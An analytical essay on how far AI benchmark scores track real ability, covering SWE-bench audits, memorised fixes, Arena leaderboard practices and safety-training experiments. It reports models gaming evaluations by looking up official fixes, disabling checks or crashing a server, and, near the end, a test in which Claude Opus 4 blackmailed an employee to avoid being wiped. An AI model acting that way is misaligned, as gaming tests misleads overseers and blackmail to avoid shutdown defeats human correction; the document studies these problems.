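In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks. It picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found that 59.4 per cent of the problems had tests or descriptions so flawed that even the best programmer would find the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

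In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original fix added a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. The tests import a function of that name, so a patch that solves the problem without one fails.

In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the task description did not ask for. One mathematical task describes a single bug, but the original contributor had fixed three and written tests for all of them. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

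OpenAI found flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks it audited, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. This is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model had failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, and did not audit the other 362.

Brand and Denain had estimated the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent. They took the five best submissions at the time, found 85 problems that none had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 (35 per cent) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved problems gave an estimate of about 6 per cent for the whole benchmark. Including the problems that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10 per cent.

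The two audits differ mostly in the share of hard problems they found unfair, which was 35 per cent for Brand and Denain and 59 per cent for OpenAI. The number of hard problems explains little of the difference. If 35 per cent of OpenAI's 138 problems were invalid, that would be 48 problems, or just under 10 per cent of the benchmark. Brand and Denain say they judged harshly on purpose, to get an upper limit, so leniency is unlikely to explain their lower figure. OpenAI may have found more because at least six people looked at each problem, and a requirement that appears only in the tests is easy to miss. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to want the benchmark dropped, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, but the same publication exposed faults in OpenAI's own results.

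Unfair tests lower scores. If all 82 problems were impossible, the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models were already close to it at 80.9 per cent. The test may therefore have caused much of the apparent slowdown in progress.

### Fixes the models had seen before

Some models had nevertheless solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test. One was a Django task whose tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which evidently came from the project's later release notes in its training data.

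OpenAI then looked for contamination in other companies' models. It had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 had the official fix, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced the changed line of the fix exactly. All the models tested could reproduce the fix or the wording of the description for some tasks.

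This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks each model had memorised. A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning might also not use it when working on the bug. The "edit_only" case is better evidence that a model used what it remembered, because the memory appears in the reasoning that led to the patch. OpenAI also says that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen.

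Other researchers had found signs of memorisation earlier. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76 per cent of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53 per cent for files outside it. The comparison is useful because a good programmer can guess many paths from a project's conventions. The paper also cites Aleithan and colleagues, who found that for about a third of successful patches, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. Brand and Denain don't regard this as a flaw, since people who report real bugs often suggest a fix and a programmer would be foolish to ignore it.

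Having seen a fix in training helps most where the tests are unfair. A skilled model that has never seen the pylint fix has to guess the name "get_annotation", while a weaker model that has seen the fix can reproduce the name. The score then depends less on skill and more on what each developer's training data included, much like the test-specific gain in the earlier selection example. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. In February 2026 it stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to do the same.

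### Tests that accept poor work

OpenAI's audit was poorly suited to finding lenient tests because it examined tasks that a model had trouble passing. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for bad patches among those that had passed. The researchers took the patches submitted by the 30 best agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) and ran them against stronger tests. Some of the new tests covered parts of the code that the old ones had missed. To create others, the researchers generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them.

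About one in five of the patches that had passed now failed. The top agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. Some of the rejected patches may have been good, though, because a new test can be too strict in the same way as an old one. Brand and Denain had warned that adding tests that only the original fix can pass would make the tasks harder or even impossible.

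### What maintainers would merge

Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a more direct comparison in March 2026. They asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in normal work. The patches came from five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The main analysis used patches that had passed the automated tests. For each patch, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. They did not know whether a human or a model had written it.

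Reviewers disagree about code, so maintainers would have rejected some patches regardless of who wrote them. To account for this, METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human-written patches. The projects had already merged all of these, but the maintainers now accepted only 68 per cent. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if a hypothetical model passes the tests on 60 per cent of tasks and maintainers would merge its patches on 34 per cent, its corrected merge rate is 34/68, or 50 per cent. The gap between its test pass rate and its merge rate shrinks from 26 percentage points to 10.

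After a correction for noise in maintainers' decisions, the models' test scores were still 24.2 points higher than their merge rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after the correction.

The correction assumes that reviewers judged human patches as strictly as AI ones. METR points out that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which had been in their projects for years. If they accepted those more readily, 68 per cent is too high a baseline and the true gap is somewhat smaller.

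Maintainers refused some patches because they did not fix the bug, or fixed it but broke something else. The tests should have caught these failures. Maintainers refused other patches that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests correctly passed these, so the score doesn't measure the share of patches a project could use.

METR also cautions that the agents had only one attempt at each patch. Human contributors can revise and resubmit a patch after reviewers comment on it, and the human patches in the study had already been through that process. The study therefore doesn't show that the models couldn't write code that maintainers would accept. METR thinks that better instructions might solve many of the quality problems and that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models.

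The study also offers weak evidence that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR kept only the models that had led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. A real difference would be worrying, because it is what one would expect if developers were improving their models specifically at passing tests.

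METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch the maintainers would have merged. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, which found unfair tests or descriptions in more than half of its hard problems. But OpenAI's engineers checked whether a correct solution could fail, while METR checked whether the patches that did fail were any good, and a bad patch can fail an unfair test. The maintainers also refused a third of the patches their own projects had accepted, so they would refuse some sound AI patches too. The sample was also small and came from only three projects.

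### The replacement had similar faults

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, argued that this was a mistake. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help and found that many tests barely checked what the task asked for. One task requires a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. In another, the tests expect the wrong answer because the benchmark's makers copied them from a version of the project that contained a bug.

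OpenAI later audited the benchmark itself. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI concluded that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

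Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that require details the instructions don't state. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI found fewer lenient tests than the LessWrong author did. The human engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. This may be because OpenAI filtered tasks using records of failed attempts, which point towards strict tests, whereas a random sample includes tasks that every model passes.

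SWE-Bench Pro also exposed answers, although OpenAI had found less memorisation than in the older SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the files supplied with each task contain the project's full history, including the official fix. Datacurve, which has its own benchmark, found Claude reading the fix there during the test. According to the American standards institute NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified had already discovered agents searching a project's history for information about later versions of the code.

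### Evaluation hacking

A model that reads the answer from a project's history is engaging in evaluation hacking. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call this evaluation cheating because the model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. They distinguish looking up the solution from gaming the grader, for instance by switching off the checks a patch has to pass.

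Hamin and Edelman searched the centre's records for both. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1 per cent of runs, and by disabling checks in at least 0.2 per cent. The rate was higher, 4.8 per cent, on an internal security test in which models had to break into a server through a particular weakness. Some models instead flooded the server with traffic until it crashed, and the grader counted that as success.

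At the help desk, it mattered whether the technician knew that tickets were not the same as service, but a benchmark's validity does not depend on any such understanding by the model. NIST argues that an unintended solution spoils the measurement even if the model broke no rule and had no way to tell what the evaluator wanted. Unintended solutions also make comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task can score lower than one that doesn't. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic created tasks that could not be solved without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

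In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say a benchmark has protocol validity if a model can't earn the score without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Under the stricter standard they propose, an audit can call a score misleading only if it shows that the test made a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the agent received credit for the result. If an agent opens a file of answers but then solves the problem without them, its score still counts.

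Where possible, Shao and colleagues also measure how much the shortcut was worth:

inflation = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it.

In the five cases with a suitable comparison, scores were inflated by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest figure comes from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems. Runs whose answers closely matched the scientific paper behind the question averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. The highest figure comes from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission, so a score can be badly inflated without any hacking by the agent.

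These are individual cases, some of which researchers built to test the method or found while constructing a benchmark. They show how much damage a shortcut can do, but not how much a typical score is inflated. Across 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks, the share with a confirmed problem also varied widely, from zero on several benchmarks to 67 per cent of successful runs on Frontier Science. On SWE-bench Verified, 23 of 106 runs had a confirmed problem, but Shao and colleagues had picked those runs because they looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't contradict the much lower rates that Hamin and Edelman found. Several of the benchmarks with the lowest rates of confirmed problems belong to Tencent, where some of the researchers work.

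### Why the faults don't cancel out

These audits found faults that push scores in different directions.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Where an auditor should look |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject good work | Too low | Tasks that models fail |
| Tests accept poor work | Too high | Tasks that models pass |
| The model has seen the answer, or can find it during the test | Too high, by different amounts for different models | Training data, and records of what the model did |

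It is tempting to hope that the errors roughly balance. Suppose a model's patches are truly correct on a share p of tasks, the tests reject a share r of correct patches, and they accept a share a of wrong ones. Then

score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a.

Clawdbytes' *DeepSWE crowns GPT-5.5 and finds Claude Opus exploiting a benchmark loophole* (2026) reports that, for SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve estimated r, the share of correct solutions rejected, at 24 per cent and a, the share of wrong solutions accepted, at 8.5 per cent. At these rates, a weak model that is right on 20 per cent of tasks would score 22 per cent, and a strong one that is right on 60 per cent would score 49 per cent, so a true lead of 40 points would shrink to 27. The errors cancel out only for a model that is right on about 26 per cent of tasks, and better models score below their true success rate.

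Datacurve markets its own benchmark as more accurate, so these rates need independent confirmation. They are also hard to reconcile with the top score of 80.3 per cent that OpenAI recorded, because with r at 24 per cent even a perfect programmer would score only 76 per cent. The tests may have been less unfair to the newest models than to the ones Datacurve examined, perhaps because the newest models were better at guessing unstated details. The newest models may also have seen some of the answers. The score alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

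### Newer models and newer benchmarks

Models have improved a great deal since METR's study, and evaluators have had to replace their benchmarks several times to keep up. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the best agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had reached about 83 per cent by June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that the company moved to a harder version of the test in September. In June, it had replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its index. According to The Decoder, that change alone lifted GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, past Claude Opus 4.8 at 73. Claude Fable 5 led with 77.

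In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, which grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, built it with maintainers who spent more than 40 hours on each task. In June, Claude Opus 4.8, then the best of the models tested, scored 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50 (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, reports further gains in coding and says the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would not have been feasible without them.

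FrontierCode addresses several faults in the older benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private, and a run that looks up the official fix scores zero. Task authors try to pass their own tests with deliberately bad code and to write a good solution that fails them. When a valid patch uses an unexpected function name, a language model can adapt the tests to fit it.

Grading for quality can also be too strict for some uses. One task requires a new function, LOG_WARNING, that prints every warning a program issues. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, but the patch scores zero because a later change to LOG_WARNING would affect only the first line. A maintainer who has to look after the program for years has good reason to reject the patch, but someone who needs the warnings to appear today could use it as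 is.

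## How researchers, developers and buyers treat benchmark scores

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, found that it had become a poor test of coding ability, and stopped reporting the scores. At least in this case, the company distinguished the score from the ability it was meant to measure. The gap that the audits found between scores and ability therefore doesn't prove that people in AI mistake one for the other.

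No published study seems to have tested directly whether AI researchers, developers or buyers treat benchmark scores as if they were the abilities being measured, so the evidence is indirect. The experiments on surrogation used managers, online workers and chess players. The prize test suggested for the help desk would be fairly easy to adapt. Engineers could choose between two models for a job, one with a higher benchmark score and the other with a much better record on a large sample of their own company's work. They would win a prize if their choice did better on new work.

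### What practitioners say

The closest evidence about what people believe benchmark scores show comes from interviews. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about how much a higher score was worth.

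The academics came closest to surrogation. One PhD student said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher", and Hardy and colleagues conclude that in research a better score was enough to make a model good. But another researcher explained that a paper won't get published if it doesn't beat the benchmark. Someone who pushes the number up for that reason understands what the field rewards, like a salesperson on commission. Another PhD student clearly distinguished the score from what it is meant to measure, saying that benchmarks were useful if they captured the problem you care about.

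People who worked on products and policy wanted more than a score. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching it, because of a benchmark. One company judged its models by hand because automated tests missed the details it cared about. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. The main hint of surrogation in this group is second-hand, from a scientist who built safety benchmarks and got nervous on hearing people say "based on this benchmark, we think this is launchable".

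Bad scores influenced decisions more than good ones. A very poor result could end a project, whereas a good one usually just led to more testing. This caution guards against accepting a weak model, but not against rejecting a good one. Some coding tests reject correct work, and a team that drops a model for failing such a test has trusted the score as much as a team that launches a model for passing one.

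Interviews are a weak way to detect surrogation, because people who no longer distinguish a measure from what it measures can't report the confusion. Asking people about the purpose and risks of benchmarks also reminds them that benchmarks have limits. Hardy and colleagues looked for interviewees with recognised expertise, who may be more careful than the average buyer.

### What benchmark papers define

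Papers that introduce benchmarks show how researchers describe their measures unprompted by an interviewer. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 such papers from six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used and how it scored them.

Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, which leaves only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks with a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half (53.4 per cent) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that most of a smaller set of 24 benchmarks did not report whether differences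 were statistically significant.

Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths. They are less comfortable when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

When a paper doesn't define reasoning, readers have nothing to compare its "reasoning score" with, and they can easily come to treat the score as what reasoning means. A vague target and an easily found number are good conditions for attribute substitution, but a missing definition doesn't show that anyone made the substitution. Researchers may leave the definition out because reviewers don't ask for one. The classification also depended partly on judgement. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

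A benchmark's label can also mislead people who don't confuse its score with the ability it is meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks of the same ability should rank the models in a similar order, and should agree with each other more than with benchmarks of a different ability. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks failed the second test, because their rankings agreed about as well across the two labels as within each. In one analysis, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did.

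One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to detect social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A buyer who takes a high score as a sign of low bias may be wrong about what BBQ measures, but may still know that the score and bias are different things.

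### What critics infer from conduct

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, make a stronger claim, that people place "disproportionate trust" in benchmarks. The team, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the problems into nine groups, ranging from poor documentation to commercial pressure and gaming. In one of their examples, a model that seemed good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20 per cent when researchers removed the images with drains from the training data.

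The review can't show how common misplaced trust is, because Eriksson and colleagues looked for publications that criticise benchmarks and left out those that only use them. If anything, the hundred critiques are evidence that many researchers know about the gap. More than half appeared in 2023 or later, so awareness seems to have been growing.

Much of what the review says about trust describes how people behave. For example, researchers report results on a dominant benchmark even when a more specialised one would suit their work better, because others in their field expect it. Eriksson and colleagues come closer to describing surrogation when they cite Schlangen's complaint that papers usually leave out the argument for why a better score "constitutes progress, and progress towards what". People who have stopped asking that question may have surrogated, but they may also think the answer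 is obvious.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has lost sight of how people will use AI. Most benchmarks test a model working alone, although many people will work with it. They cite research by Bansal and others in which making a model more accurate could make a person and the model less effective as a team, because people found the model harder to predict. They write that the field often implicitly treats solo performance as "the only question worth asking". If researchers really believed this, it would be surrogation on a large scale, but the paper also gives a simpler reason for testing models alone, which is that recruiting people is slow and expensive.

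### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, offers better evidence of what companies do when a score matters to them. The public website began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. The method finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, on the assumption that the chance of model A beating model B is

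1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52 per cent. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, and two models that have never been matched directly can be compared through shared opponents. The scores measure which answers visitors prefer, so they are a reasonable guide to capability only when visitors can tell good answers from bad ones.

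In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited data from about two million of these contests. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 in the same three months. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

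Suppose a company submits several equally good versions of a model. Because the number of votes is limited, the version with the highest score has probably been lucky. If the standard error is 10 points, the higher-scoring of two versions will score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the difference. But a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model.

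In practice, the versions would differ in quality. Suppose their true strengths also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 28 points above the company's average version, with about half of that gap due to real strength and half to luck. This is another example of regressional Goodhart. The size of the effect on the real leaderboard is uncertain. The paper's simulation doesn't resolve this, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another gives about 50 from testing 20.

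### The operators' reply

Arena's operators rejected much of this. According to The Decoder, they replied that the ranking includes only the model a company releases, not the results of private tests, and that submitting many versions doesn't automatically give an advantage. If a released model starts again with fresh votes, the 14 points of luck will disappear as those votes come in, which resolves half of the objection. The other 14 will remain, because a company with 27 attempts is more likely than a university with one to find a version that voters like.

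Singh and colleagues also objected that Arena shows some companies' models far more often than others, which gives those companies more data on what visitors ask and prefer. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This policy is sensible for a website, but it still gives the leading companies more data.

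Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps a model by training versions with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely resembles the Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Performance on other tasks barely improved. Training a model this way to climb the ranking would be operational distortion. The experiment shows that it would work, but not that any company has done it. Several of the researchers also had a stake in the result, because they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and thought its own model was shown too rarely.

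### Competitors and their audience

Private testing looks much more like deliberate competition for rank than surrogation. A company that submits 27 versions to find the one voters like best understands how the ranking works. It also has good reason to want a high rank, which attracts press and customers whether or not the model is the most capable.

Surrogation could still occur when the company decides which version to release. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often have several candidates, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can influence the choice. A manager might then sincerely believe that the version voters prefer is the most capable. The records of private tests don't show whether this happens, because they don't include anyone's reasons for choosing a version.

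At Wells Fargo, surrogation described the people who read the numbers better than those who produced them, and the same may be true of benchmark scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes technology executives reciting their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. The executives presumably expect the score to impress, but shareholders can be impressed by it and still treat it as only a rough sign of quality.

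Buyers seem to want more than a rank. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that companies are no longer satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their own work, but it gives no figures. Slightly better evidence comes from *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached an annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026. Customers who found the free ranking sufficient would have little reason to pay for a detailed analysis. However, some of the customers are AI developers, who may want the analysis to help them climb the ranking.

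People may also rely on scores because they have nothing better. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. A developer who knows this and still works to raise a score may be making a poor decision, but hasn't confused the score with what it is meant to measure.

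### Famous problems as a benchmark

Mathematicians have raised a similar concern about unsolved problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies harm the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

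Solving famous problems was a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding while people did the solving, because they usually had to develop new ideas that other mathematicians could then use elsewhere. An AI system might solve such a problem with a correct proof that nobody learns much from.

The statement is not evidence that the companies have surrogated. A company that knows the difference between a proof and understanding could still pursue famous problems for publicity and as a very hard public test.

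There is also a good case for valuing the solutions themselves. Solving an open problem produces a new answer, whereas a model that answers a benchmark question adds only a score, because the answer is already known. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments have now lost their support, which is useful to know even if the proof offers little insight.

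Solutions can lead to understanding too. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The medallists' worry is still reasonable for less famous results, because fewer people will look for simpler proofs of them.

### When distrust misleads

People can also trust scores too little. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, and had predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems, would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026. Models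 had reached 94 per cent by September.

Later results are better evidence that the score was a good measure than the low forecast is, since scores on a contaminated benchmark could also beat forecasts. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came in October. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The models can't have memorised solutions that nobody had found. Anyone who had attributed the 94 per cent to memorised answers and concluded that AI was still weak at mathematics would have been badly wrong.

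This evidence suggests that the score reflected a real and general ability. But it covers only one benchmark and a handful of results, and the systems that solved the open problems may not be the ones that scored 94 per cent. It falls far short of the trial-level evidence needed to establish statistical surrogacy.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues more broadly that if progress in machine learning is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked, because competing on leaderboards has been the main way the field advances. This is persuasive about the field as a whole, though many individual scores could still be inflated. It also makes the findings by Desai and colleagues seem less worrying. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same order, they are poor at telling the two abilities apart, but either may be good enough for a buyer who just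 wants a stronger model.

Distrusting a score can lead to a larger error than believing it, as in the earlier selection example. Before developers began tuning to the benchmark, a buyer who took a score of 2 at face value overestimated the model by 0.4. A buyer who ignored the score and assumed that the model was average would have underestimated it by 1.6. Even after the tuning, the two buyers would have been equally wrong.

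## Experiments in which AI models are trained towards a safety measure

AI developers can run experiments in which they train copies of one model in different ways, measure how much each kind of training improves a safety score, and check whether the models also behave better in situations the safety test leaves out. Buyers can only compare a score with whatever other evidence they have.

Training adjusts a model towards whatever the developer rewards, without requiring it to believe anything about what the reward stands for, so a model that learns to pass a test in this way is not surrogating. Much simpler systems can also fit a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid organisms that replicated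 quickly, so they checked replication rates during test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during those episodes. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

In the cases of the organisms and the cars, only the people who read the results could have surrogated. An official, for example, might have taken a low laboratory reading to mean that the car was clean on the road. A developer who takes a better safety score to mean a safer model may be making the same mistake.

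### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of tests that put AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model works as an email assistant with a strong goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It can accept the decision, object through proper channels, or threaten to reveal the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee up to 96 per cent of the time. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

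The construct is whether Claude behaves ethically when it works on its own, and the measure is how often it misbehaves in these scenarios. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the longer research version of *Teaching Claude Why*, used the scenarios to compare several kinds of training. They worked mostly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished their initial training on large amounts of text before Anthropic published the scenarios, so neither could have learned about them from that text.

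The researchers think the misbehaviour came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had to act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

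### Training on near-copies of the test

The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent.

Next, the researchers changed the responses. They had Claude write them with extra instructions to think carefully about its role and be open about its doubts, then deleted these instructions from the training data. The assistant still did the right thing in every transcript, but now it more often explained why. This reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with roughly three times as much data.

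Training on near-copies of the tests made the problem look nearly solved on the tests themselves, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

### Advice, reasons and stories

Another set of training data looked quite unlike the tests. In these conversations, a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude is never in danger of being wiped and has nothing to gain from giving bad advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid wants to let automatic defences disrupt more of the network without waiting for human approval. Claude declines to pick a new limit and suggests ways to respond faster while people keep control of the riskier decisions.

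This training worked as well on the tests as training on the largest set of near-copies, but used about 1/28 as much data. It also produced the best result on the separate assessment.

| Training | Test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies showing the right conduct | Average of three | 22% | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | Average of three | 22% | About 3% |
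| The same, with about three times the data | Average of three | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | Average of three | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | Average of three | 22% | 19% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, so training on the same kind of dilemmas with less careful answers achieved very little.

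The last row of the table gives the result of a test of whether a model can learn from reading about good conduct. The researchers trained models on invented documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't written to be about blackmail. These models started from an earlier stage of training than Sonnet 4, so their 19 per cent can't be compared directly with the 1 per cent for advice.

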